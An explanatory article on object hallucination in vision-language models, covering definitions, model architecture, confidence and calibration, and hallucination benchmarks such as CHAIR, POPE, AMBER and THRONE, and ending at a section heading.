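# Object hallucination in vision-language models

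## What object hallucination is and how a vision-language model describes a picture

Object hallucination occurs when a computer program that describes pictures names an object that is not in the picture. In one early example, a captioning program described a photograph of a plate of broccoli as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compares this caption with the output of two simpler models. One used only the picture and listed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The other used only the words written so far, and its top guesses for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl, so "fork" was a likely way to end the sentence even though it did not match the photograph.

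Vision-language models have since replaced those captioning programs. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text; many papers call it a multimodal large language model. These models still name objects that are not in the picture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had six freely downloadable models describe 5,000 photographs and checked the objects named against the photographs' labels. The share of named objects that were absent ranged from 15% for Google's Gemma-4-E4B to 26% for the much older InstructBLIP-7B, with 21% for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. All six models are small, and such labels are imperfect.

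Object hallucination is narrowly defined as a model's statement that an object is in the image when it is not. The statement can be part of a long description or just a "yes" to the question "Is there a fork in the image?"

Object hallucination is easy to confuse with several other errors, none of which adds an object that isn't in the picture. If a photograph shows a white plate with a fork on its left, calling the plate blue gets an attribute wrong, and placing the fork on the right gets a relation wrong. Leaving out the fork is an omission. Garbling the restaurant's name printed on a napkin is an error in reading text. Calling broccoli a root vegetable is a factual error about the world, because the claim would be false next to any photograph.

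Surveys classify hallucinations differently. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, use "object hallucination" to cover errors of category (or existence), attribute and relation. In their example, a model added benches, a fence and clouds to a scene (category), wrongly described some blossoms as pink (attribute), and wrongly described some of the people as standing around a woman and watching her (relation). Only the benches, fence and clouds are object hallucinations in the narrow sense. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, first separate answers that are unfaithful to the input from answers that contradict established knowledge. They class mistaking the Louvre for the pyramids of Egypt as an error of knowledge.

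Omission has also been treated inconsistently. Rohrbach and colleagues set it aside because a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything. *DO-Bench* (2026), however, includes cases where a model denies an object that is clearly there. Such a denial is a false statement, unlike an omission, but neither adds an object, so both fall outside the narrow definition. Omission still matters when interpreting any score, because a model that names one object per picture will seldom name an absent one. It therefore helps to read the score alongside coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the answer mentions.

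### Borderline cases

The hardest case to classify is a real object given the wrong name, such as a cat called a dog. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as an attribute error and reserves "existence" for objects that correspond to nothing in the picture. *HalluScope* (2026) groups errors of presence, absence or category under one "object" type. Taken literally, the narrow definition includes the dog, since the answer places a dog in a picture that has none. An automatic check against a list of labels would count it too. But the dog is probably a different kind of failure from the fork, because something in the picture prompted "dog" and a sharper image might have corrected it, while nothing on the plate corresponded to the fork.

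Some apparent naming errors are only differences in vocabulary. Most of the photographs in this research come from COCO, a Microsoft collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. These include "dining table" but not "coffee table", so a coffee table has no label, though most people would call it a table. Rohrbach and colleagues addressed this by also accepting objects that people had mentioned in their own captions. Chen and colleagues at Princeton had to drop "orange" from their main results because the matching program kept mistaking the colour for the fruit. A test that checks only for kinds of object also misses counting errors. If a picture shows one car and the answer mentions two, the second car is arguably an absent object, but the test will mark "car" correct.

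Whether an inference about something out of frame counts as a hallucination depends on its wording. Suppose a photograph shows a woman holding a taut lead that runs off the edge of the picture. "She is walking a dog" is very likely true, but it is a hallucination because no dog is visible in the image. "The lead suggests a dog out of frame" is not a hallucination, because it makes the same inference without placing the dog in the picture. A program that searches for the word "dog" will mark both answers wrong.

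Annotators sometimes miss objects that are in the picture. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled the 500 COCO photographs behind POPE, a widely used test that asks yes-or-no questions about whether a named object is in an image. The original annotators had overlooked people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a sliver of carrot in some coleslaw. They had also marked objects that were not there, such as "broccoli" that was parsley. Among questions with the official answer "no", 1.7% had the wrong answer and another 4.3% were ambiguous. Among the "yes" questions, 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The ambiguous questions mostly depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear. *TIDE* (2020), an analysis of object detectors on COCO, found similar ambiguity with reflections and action figures, and traced a surprising number of the detectors'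 most confident "errors" to faulty labels.

For an accurate model, faults in the POPE labels can outnumber the model's real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a system that decides when a single look at an image is enough, lists 234 such single-look answers that were wrong according to the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and 41 were removed as ambiguous, which leaves 56 real mistakes, about a quarter of the total.

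### From pixels to words

Most current models consist of a vision encoder, a connecting layer and a language decoder. Any of these parts can cause the model to mention an object that isn't in the picture.

The vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, each a long row of numbers. As Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, explains, the usual encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches, converts each patch into a vector, and then mixes information between the vectors so that each one also reflects its surroundings. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) the patches are 16 pixels wide and the decoder receives at most 1,120 image vectors, or as few as 70 at the lowest setting. The trouble here is with things that are small, dark or blurred. The handle of a spoon might cover two or three patches, and the encoder could give them vectors very close to those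 of a fork. (One member of the Gemma 4 family, the 12B model, has no separate encoder. A single matrix multiplication converts patches of 48 by 48 pixels, and the decoder has to do the recognising.)

The connecting layer converts image vectors into the format of the decoder's own word vectors. In the model described in Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one, so a square picture 448 pixels wide, cut into 16-pixel patches, would start as 784 vectors and end as 196. In the older Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors then enter the decoder's input like the vectors of any other token (a word or piece of a word). *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) also describes connectors that extract a small fixed set of vectors from the image, and models that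 feed image information into the decoder through extra layers inside it. With any of these designs, detail can be lost at this point, or a vector can end up closer to the wrong word than to the right one.

The language decoder is usually by far the largest part. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a language model of 743 billion, through a connecting layer of 50 million. The decoder writes the answer one token at a time. If x is the image, q the question and a₁, a₂, a₃ the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

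p(answer | x, q) = p(a₁ | x, q) × p(a₂ | x, q, a₁) × p(a₃ | x, q, a₁, a₂) × …

Each factor depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written. Without the image x, only the language prior remains, which is the decoder's prediction from text alone. After "A plate of food with broccoli and a", the prior makes "fork" likely whatever is on the plate, because forks and plates of food appear together so often in the training data, a pattern researchers call co-occurrence.

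The prior can be strong. Lee and colleagues tested their combined model on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions about images, with and without the images. It scored 56.8% with them and 42.3% without them, while guessing would score 12.2%, so about two thirds of its advantage over guessing didn't depend on the images. The prior is useful when the text contains the answer, but when the text only makes an object likely, it can lead the model to describe something that isn't in the picture, such as a fork on a plate.

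The Princeton team tested which hallucinated objects came from the language prior by giving each model its own caption again with a blank grey image in place of the photograph. If the model still predicted the same object word, they classed the hallucination as language-based. The remaining cases depend on the image in some way, though language may also have contributed to them.

To compute each new token, the decoder assigns weights to all the image and text vectors before it. Image attention is the share of that weight on the image vectors. A low share while the model writes "fork" suggests that the word came from the text. Across the six models in Chen and colleagues' study, a score built on image attention ranked a randomly chosen absent object as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one about 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. But ranking objects by how late they appeared in the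 caption did almost as well, at 80%. The attention score may therefore reflect a word's position more than whether the model used the image.

The last step is choosing a token. Suppose the decoder gives "fork" a probability of 0.4 and "carrot" 0.3, with the rest spread over many less likely words (these numbers are made up). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model would write "fork" every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the model would write "fork" in about four runs out of ten, and occasionally an unlikely word that neither the picture nor the sentence supports. Developers often exclude the least likely tokens. Lee and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability.

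Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for every later token. If the model mentions a fork that isn't in the picture, it becomes more likely to mention a knife as well. Many recent models, including Gemma 4, can write out their reasoning before the answer. This gives an early error more text to affect, but it also gives the model a chance to correct the error before the user reads the answer.

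### What "confident" can mean

Papers on hallucination often describe a wrong answer as confident, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. The simplest meaning is that the answer is unhedged, as in "There is a fork" rather than "There may be a fork". Wording depends partly on training. Google DeepMind reports that including examples of hedging and refusal in Gemma 4's training data improved its factual accuracy scores without lowering its other scores. A model trained without such examples may not hedge simply because most captions don't.

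A second sense is high token probability. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote:

c = (1/T) × [p(a₁ | x, q) + p(a₂ | x, q, a₁) + … ], for an answer of T tokens

This takes little computation for anyone with access to the model's probabilities, but it measures how predictable the wording was, which is not quite the same as how likely the claim is to be true. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) gives the example of "left ventricle", "the left ventricular region" and "left", which may all be the same correct answer but split the probability between them. Predictability and truth differ more in free description. The word for a real napkin may get a low probability because the sentence could have continued in many other true ways, and the word for an absent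 fork may get a high one from the prior. On the Princeton captions, the probability of the object word separated absent objects from real ones only 70% of the time.

In the third sense, confidence is a percentage the model writes, such as "90%", when the user asks how sure it is. The model generates that number as text, and it can have little to do with the underlying token probabilities. Ferdous tested two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 photographs of food under 19 conditions, with four possible names for each dish. SmolVLM mostly gave no number. Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, including severe darkness, where its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. Under strong glare, where Qwen2-VL made 13 mistakes, token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated number. In severe darkness,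 where it made 78 mistakes, token probability did so only 62% of the time. Neither signal was much use in darkness, and that result probably deserves the most weight, because many of the study's more striking comparisons rest on a handful of errors.

Larger and newer models have a version of the same problem. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) elicited confidence scores from Qwen3-VL-4B just before and just after it wrote things like "wait" or "let me recheck" while working on mathematical problems with images. In 78.5% of cases, the score changed by no more than two points out of a hundred. In one example, the model corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence in that answer nine out of ten.

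Calibration is how closely a model's expressed confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it marks 80%. The standard summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. A well-known weakness of this measure is that a model that marks every answer 90% and is right nine times in ten has a calibration error of zero, although its confidence is useless for finding the one wrong answer. Ferdous found this pattern on clear photographs. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained specifically for calibration had a low error of 0.081 although its confidence hardly depended on its reasoning.

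Users would often prefer that a model abstain rather than give a doubtful answer, either by declining to answer or by saying that the image does not show what they asked about. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with questions about videos, counts a response that begins with doubt and then picks a side as an answer, not an abstention. Many tests offer "unanswerable" as an option, which measures whether a model can judge a question when prompted to do so. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the model will abstain unprompted, when someone just asks what colour the fork is.

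Current models are not very reliable at judging when to abstain. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested this with spatial questions, some of them unanswerable because something blocked the view. No model reached 55% on both precision (the share of its abstentions that were warranted) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained). In a free description there is no question to decline, so a model can abstain only by leaving out the doubtful object, which lowers its coverage score if the object was in the picture.

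### The word "hallucination"

In psychology, a hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but has no outside stimulus. Around 2000, computer vision researchers adopted the word for a useful technique, enlarging a blurry image and filling in plausible detail. Chen and colleagues trace this history in their survey. The 2018 study with the broccoli plate and fork introduced the negative sense to image captioning, where a hallucination is an object that appears in the caption but not in the scene. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) extended this sense to vision-language models and introduced the POPE test.

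Some people object to the term "hallucination". *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists attempts to replace it, partly out of concern that it gives software human characteristics, and *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) warns that it misleads if taken literally. The usual alternative is "confabulation", the clinical word for producing false memories without any intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) argues that this word does not imply that a model has sensory experiences and carries less stigma for people with mental illness. Critics reply that it also comes from psychiatry and also humanises the software. "Confabulation" is arguably the better term for the fork, which had no counterpart in the picture, while "misidentification" would do for the cat described as a dog. Many authors use "hallucination" and "confabulation" interchangeably.

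## Measuring absent objects against labelled photographs

To automatically count the absent objects a model reports, researchers need photographs whose contents people have already listed. They can compare each list with the objects the model names when describing the photograph, or with its "yes" or "no" answers to questions about one object at a time. CHAIR is the standard score for descriptions, and POPE is the standard set of questions.

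### Scoring descriptions with CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018. The scoring program splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks each word up in a list of synonyms for COCO's 80 object categories, so "player" counts as "person". It handles compounds such as "hot dog" separately to avoid counting a hot dog as a dog. It ignores words outside the list, so a caption can mention a nonexistent napkin without penalty. The program then compares these objects with the annotators' labels and with captions that people wrote for the same photograph, and it counts an object as absent if it appears in neither.

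CHAIR has two versions, one for mentions and one for whole captions:

CHAIRᵢ = (absent objects mentioned) / (all objects mentioned)

CHAIRₛ = (captions with at least one absent object) / (all captions)

Suppose a model captions three photographs, naming 6, 4 and 2 objects, and two of the six objects in the first caption are absent from the photograph. CHAIRᵢ is 2/12, or 16.7%, and CHAIRₛ is 1/3, or 33%. If the two absent objects had been in different captions, CHAIRᵢ would still be 16.7% but CHAIRₛ would be 67%. Some later tests calculate the share of absent objects in each caption and average the results, which gives 11.1% for the original three captions. A "CHAIR score" quoted without its formula could be any of these three measures.

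CHAIR captures something people care about. Rohrbach and colleagues asked people to rate captions from five models for 500 photographs, then compared the ratings with CIDEr, a widely used score that measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. The ratings correlated weakly with CIDEr alone (0.28) and only slightly better with CIDEr and CHAIR combined (0.32).

CHAIR is less suited to vision-language models, which write longer and more varied text. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* applied it to five early models in 2023 and found that the scores depended heavily on the wording of the request. The model LLaVA had a CHAIRᵢ of 10.5% when asked to "generate a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description". Its captions were also about 40% longer with the second wording. The change of wording also reversed the ranking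 of LLaVA and another model, MultiModal-GPT.

Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, point out that a model could get a perfect CHAIR score by naming one real object once and answering "A natural scene" for every other photograph. They also show that CHAIR's word matching makes mistakes, such as finding a chair in "toilet seat". In another case, it counted people in a description of a fruit shop that called the display inviting to shoppers, although the description didn't place any shoppers there. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that 91% of CHAIR's judgements were correct. A 9% error rate is tolerable when a model invents a third of its objects, but a serious problem when it invents one in twenty.

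### What the 2018 captioning programs got wrong

On the usual COCO test photographs, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an absent object, depending on the program. The best program, Neural Baby Talk, built its sentences around the output of an object detector. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of the absent objects. For almost every program, the most common absent object was a dining table, often mentioned after the word "sitting". Most programs did worse on photographs that combined objects that had never appeared together in training. For TopDown, a strong program that could focus on different regions of the picture, the share of captions with an absent object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

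Training a program to get a high CIDEr score often increased the share of its captions that mentioned an absent object. With this training, TopDown's CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but that share also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. The share rose by less in two similar programs, didn't change in one older program and fell slightly in another. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr doesn't penalise absent objects enough. If most of a sentence matches what people wrote, one invented table lowers the score only slightly. Another program was trained to write captions that a second network couldn't tell from human ones. Its CIDEr score fell by about a fifth, and its share of captions with an absent object fell from 10.7% to 8.2%.

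Rohrbach and colleagues also used the two simpler models from the broccoli example to try to find out where the wrong words came from. Image consistency is the probability that a model given only the picture assigns to the wrong word. Language consistency is one divided by the wrong word's rank among the predictions of a model given only the preceding words. If "fork" is that model's top prediction, the word's language consistency is 1, and if it is the third, the score is 1/3.

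They then removed parts of TopDown step by step, producing five versions that mentioned absent objects in 10.8% to 25.7% of their captions. The more a version hallucinated, the more its errors tended to resemble those of the text-only model rather than the picture-only model. During training, the simplest version's errors looked language-driven at first and image-driven later, so it probably learned to write fluent captions before it learned to use the picture.

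This was early evidence that the language prior leads models to mention absent objects, but it is only a correlation across variants of a single program. The two scores measure resemblance and can't show what caused an error, because a dining table can be both a likely word in the sentence and what a blurry brown surface looks like.

### Asking yes-or-no questions with POPE

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) avoids the problem of interpreting descriptions by using questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" For each of 500 COCO photographs, it includes questions about three objects that are there and three that aren't. It has three versions of 3,000 questions each, which differ only in their absent objects. The random version uses any absent objects, the popular version uses the ones most common across the whole collection, and the adversarial version uses the ones that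 most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. For a plate of broccoli with no cutlery, the random version might include a question about a giraffe, the popular version one about a person and the adversarial version one about a fork. A wider edition adds photographs from two other collections, A-OKVQA and GQA, for a total of 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

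POPE's main score is F1, which combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the present objects to which it answers "yes":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers "yes" to everything gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right, so its accuracy and precision are both 50%. Its recall is 100%, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. A model that flips a coin also has an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of only 50%, and a model that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero. None of the three uses the picture, so F1 is hard to interpret without the share of questions to which the model answered "yes".

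Several early models behaved almost exactly like the first of these. The original POPE results, from 2023, are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, adversarial | F1, adversarial | "Yes" answers, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3% | 50.7% | 66.8% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 50.8% | 67.0% | 99.1% |
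| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 66.6% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 74.4% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

For the top three rows, POPE measured little except yes-bias, the tendency to answer "yes" whatever the picture shows. InstructBLIP's results are more informative. Its recall was about the same in both versions, so nearly all of its 14-point drop in accuracy came from wrongly saying "yes" to absent objects that usually appear with the ones in the photograph. We would expect this if co-occurrence drives the errors.

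The POPE paper also argues that its test is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 ranged only from 66.7% to 68.7%, while across four wordings of a caption request, its CHAIRᵢ ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. But LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly everything, so its F1 would have stayed close to 66.7% whatever the wording. The comparison would have been more convincing with a model that answered "no" more often.

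### Wrong labels, missing questions and high scores

Wrong labels affect some models much more than others. Neuhaus and Hein found far more errors among POPE's "yes" labels than among its "no" labels, so the original labels favour models that lean towards "yes". When parsley is labelled "broccoli", for example, a model that answers "yes" gets credit for a mistake, and a model that correctly answers "no" loses a point.

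Correcting the labels changed the rankings. Among the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, InternVL2.5-26B came first on the original labels, averaged over the three versions, and tenth on the corrected ones. It had answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions. The larger InternVL2.5-78B, which had answered "yes" to 44%, rose from twelfth to second. PaliGemma2-3B, one of the models most inclined to say "no", rose from fourteenth to fourth. The top fifteen models on the original labels were within four F1 points of each other, which is partly why the order changed so easily.

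Correcting the labels roughly doubled the number of "yes" answers counted as wrong for most models in the random version. The original labels had hidden about half of these errors by wrongly marking the same objects as present. An improvement of a point or two on the original random version therefore probably reflects agreement with COCO's annotators as much as accuracy.

The error rates also limit the score. By Neuhaus and Hein's counts, someone who answered every clear question correctly would disagree with about 5.5% of the official answers. Another 9% of the questions are ambiguous, and the score on those would depend on whether the person shared the annotators' definitions. So a perfect observer would score between about 85% and 95%. *SpecLook* reports that Qwen3-VL-2B, a model small enough to run on a single ordinary graphics card, gets 92.1% on the random version, 89.1% on the popular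 one and 87.6% on the adversarial one, all within that range. Researchers still use POPE in late 2026, but with its original labels it can hardly show that one good model is better than another. Corrected labels help only partly, because many models already answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly.

Another weakness of POPE is that it leaves out most of the possible questions. Kaul and colleagues calculated that it asks about at most 12 of COCO's 80 kinds of object in any one photograph. Their version, POPE-C, asks about all 80 in each of 5,000 photographs. On POPE-C, LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 82% to 59%, and an earlier LLaVA's fell from 58% to 8%.

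Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination, but some of the drop in precision comes simply from asking about more absent objects. Suppose a photograph contains 3 of the 80 kinds of object, and a model answers "yes" for all three and for 5% of the absent ones. If it is asked about three absent objects, it makes 0.15 false claims on average, and its precision is about 95%. If it is asked about all 77, it makes about four, and its precision falls to about 44%, although the model is no worse. POPE-C is the better guide for a program that searches a picture for everything it might contain, while POPE is closer to what happens when a person asks about a few plausible things.

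Both versions are limited to the 80 kinds of object, which include forks and dining tables but not napkins, curtains or clouds. The POPE paper tried to get around this by listing the objects with a segmentation program, which divides a picture into labelled regions. MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial version fell from 71% to 63% as a result, though the new lists were more detailed and may have made the questions harder. Using the program also replaces the annotators' errors with the program's.

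### AMBER

In *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to fix several of these problems. They took 1,004 photographs from the unlabelled part of COCO and the free photo site Unsplash, so that models would not have trained on labels for them. They listed everything visible in each photograph, including background such as carpet and floor, which gave 337 kinds of object in total. They also listed objects that were absent from each photograph but that a model would be likely to hallucinate.

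The request is just "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns, discards any that aren't among the 337 and calculates four scores for each answer. CHAIR is again the share of named objects that are absent, and Cover is the answer's coverage of the listed objects. Hal records whether the answer contains any absent object. Cog is the share of named objects that come from the list of likely inventions. The published figures are averages over all answers:

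| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6% | 50.1% | 76.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6% | 63.0% | 65.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8% | 52.2% | 38.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 57.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 67.1% | 30.7% |

The last two rows show why coverage matters. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had a lower share of absent objects than Qwen-VL, but more of its answers included at least one, probably because it named more objects per answer. Wang and colleagues also found that when the same model gave longer answers, both coverage and hallucination rose. The freely downloadable models tended to wrongly mention people, while GPT-4V tended to wrongly mention sky, sun and clouds, which are not among COCO's 80 labels.

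AMBER also has 14,216 yes-or-no questions, of which 4,924 ask whether an object exists in the image. The right answer to all of the existence questions is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get every one right. This is the opposite weakness to that of POPE's F1, which favours models that answer "yes". GPT-4V was right on 90% of the existence questions and the original LLaVA on 4%, which again mostly reflects each model's tendency to answer "no". AMBER's noun extraction also has familiar faults, such as counting the "water" in "water bottle" as an object.

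### Tests that change the picture or the question

POPE compares answers about different objects in different photographs, so it gives little information about why a model was wrong. Several newer tests make a controlled change and compare the answers before and after.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Zhou and colleagues, presents POPEv2. It pairs 500 photographs from COCO's training set with copies in which a black patch covers one object. The model answers the same question about both. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly said "yes" to 95% of the originals but "no" to only 49% of the copies. For InternVL2-8B the figures were 85% and 64%. In the Qwen2-VL family, the smallest model correctly said "no" to 94% of the copies, the middle one to 78% and the largest to 64%.

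Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on associations from their training instead of the picture. The results fit that interpretation, but the patch allows another. If a woman and a girl are looking at a black rectangle where a laptop used to be, "there is a laptop" is a reasonable guess about what the rectangle covers. It is still wrong about what is visible, but it's a different failure from inventing a laptop on an empty table. Since all 500 photographs come from the training set, these scores alone also can't show that familiarity with the photographs caused the errors.

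*DO-Bench* (April 2026) tries to separate errors caused by weak perception from errors caused by pressure in the question. It has 124 scenes, generated by an image model, with ten questions about each. Every scene contains one unexpected object and lacks one expected object, which an editing program has removed. To put pressure on the model, some questions begin with increasingly strong false hints, such as "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that there is no such object. To make perception easier, other questions omit the hint and crop the picture more and more closely around the unexpected object.

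*DO-Bench* summarises the answers in two scores out of 100. PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the percentage of cropped pictures in which the model denies the object. PriorRobust measures how well the model resists the false hints, averaged over present and absent objects:

| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6% | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7% | 67.9 | 21.8 |
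| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8% | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The bottom three were recent commercial models when the test came out, and newer versions have since replaced them. Even the best of them got more than a tenth of the questions wrong.

PerceptionAbility falls only when a model denies an object that is there, so a model that always answers "yes" would get 100. The similar scores of InstructBLIP and GPT-5.2 are therefore misleading as evidence that they recognise objects about equally well. PriorRobust is harder to inflate. A model that always gave the same answer would get 50, and a model that was right without a hint and then agreed with every hint would get about 17. InstructBLIP's 8.4 means it mostly repeated whatever claim was in the question.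 The gap between 8.4 and GPT-5.2's 84.6 is probably the clearest sign of progress in the table.

The "prior" in this test is a false statement by the user, so a model that rejects it could still make errors caused by its decoder's own language prior. The scenes are also artificial, although *DO-Bench* reports the same trends in a small check with 50 real photographs.

### Several pictures at once

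*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to questions about two to ten pictures. Its test, MIOH, has 3,484 questions about existence, number, attributes and position. Some cover the whole set ("Is there at least one zebra in any of these images?"), some require a comparison, and some require the model to find the picture that fits a description. The test deliberately includes small or partly hidden objects, and scenes that lack an expected object, such as a kitchen without a frying pan. The existence and counting questions use a corrected version of COCO's labels.

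The 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 64.4%, GPT-5 got 63.1%, and the best freely downloadable model, Qwen2-VL-7B, got 49.1%. The easiest questions asked only whether an object appeared anywhere in the set of pictures. The hardest asked for the right picture, and average accuracy on these was 34.2%, falling to 26.7% when the description included an attribute such as a colour. Models often answered correctly that a red car was somewhere in the set but chose the wrong picture.

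These scores can't be read as hallucination rates because they also count errors that the narrow definition excludes, such as counting seven cars instead of eight or picking the third picture instead of the second. The questions also differ in how easy they are to guess. MIOH does show that success on "Is there a zebra?" is a poor predictor of whether a model can keep track of which picture the zebra was in. *LIVE* (2026), released in November, examines this more closely by always supplying four pictures and varying how many of them the question concerns.

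Researchers often build tests by collecting one model's mistakes and having people label them, but these tests become less relevant when newer models replace that one. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,600 deliberately false descriptions, written by people in four languages, with 18,400 answers from five models. The collection is for testing hallucination detectors, not for ranking the models. Annotators agreed more about the human-written errors than about the models' errors. The labels also separate inventions, like the fork, from mischaracterisations, like the cat called a dog, a distinction that neither CHAIR nor POPE makes.

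### Whether descriptions and yes-or-no answers agree

Kaul and colleagues built THRONE to test whether models that do well on POPE also write accurate descriptions, in which case the choice between the two kinds of test would hardly matter. They asked 11 models to "Describe this image in detail" for 5,000 COCO photographs. Three small language models then read each description and answered whether it implied that each of the 80 kinds of object was in the picture, with three wordings of the question. A result counted only if all nine answers agreed. Using language models avoids the shopper problem, because they can tell a hypothetical shopper from a real one. When checked against human judgements, THRONE was right 96% of the time and CHAIR 91%.

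THRONE's main score combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision, because inventing an object is worse than leaving one out. Kaul and colleagues ranked the 11 models by this score and by POPE. The rank correlation was 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation with the complete POPE-C was 0.4. LLaVA 1.5, for example, had a higher F1 on POPE than its predecessor (86% compared with 73%) but a lower THRONE score (67 compared with 77). Most of the absent objects in the descriptions were inventions, not confusions between similar things such as a squash racket and a tennis racket.

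The abstract of *THRONE* describes the two kinds of hallucination as "often anti-correlated", which is stronger than the figures support. Both correlations are positive, and with only 11 models a value of 0.2 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a fairly strong positive one. By contrast, ranking the nine models in AMBER's published results by CHAIR and by accuracy on the existence questions gives a correlation of 0.80. The difference may come from the choice of models. AMBER's nine include GPT-4V, which was best at both tasks, and some early models that were bad at both, while *THRONE* compared only models of about the same size. The two kinds of test plausibly give similar rankings when models differ greatly in quality, but not when the differences are small.

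The POPE paper had also reported close agreement, but between each model's answers and its own captions. It took objects to which a model had answered "no" and checked whether the same model mentioned them in its captions. InstructBLIP mentioned none of 1,303 such objects, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned 5 of 1,445. These two models therefore seldom mentioned objects they had said were absent, but this doesn't show that a model with fewer false "yes" answers than another will write better descriptions. InstructBLIP's captions in that study were also very short, about a twelfth of the length of LLaVA's when both were asked for a brief description, so they had little room for contradictions.

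InstructBLIP's results show why figures from different tests are hard to compare. The share of absent objects among those it named was 2.5% in the short captions of the POPE paper, 8.8% in AMBER, 29% in THRONE and 26% in the 2026 Princeton study described earlier. The model hardly changed between these studies. The differences come from the request, the length of the answer, the list of objects and the way of averaging.

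Answering a question about an image also differs from describing it, because the question can name an object the model wouldn't have mentioned on its own. Kaul and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a man hanging clothes from the back of a moving car. LLaVA-1.5 described the scene without mentioning a traffic light, but said "yes" when asked whether there was one. In a description, the model has to introduce the object itself, and how often it does so depends on the description's length. A gain on POPE, which trials of contrastive decoding usually report, is therefore weak evidence that a remedy makes descriptions more accurate.

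## Theory and training data: why a model may name what it cannot see

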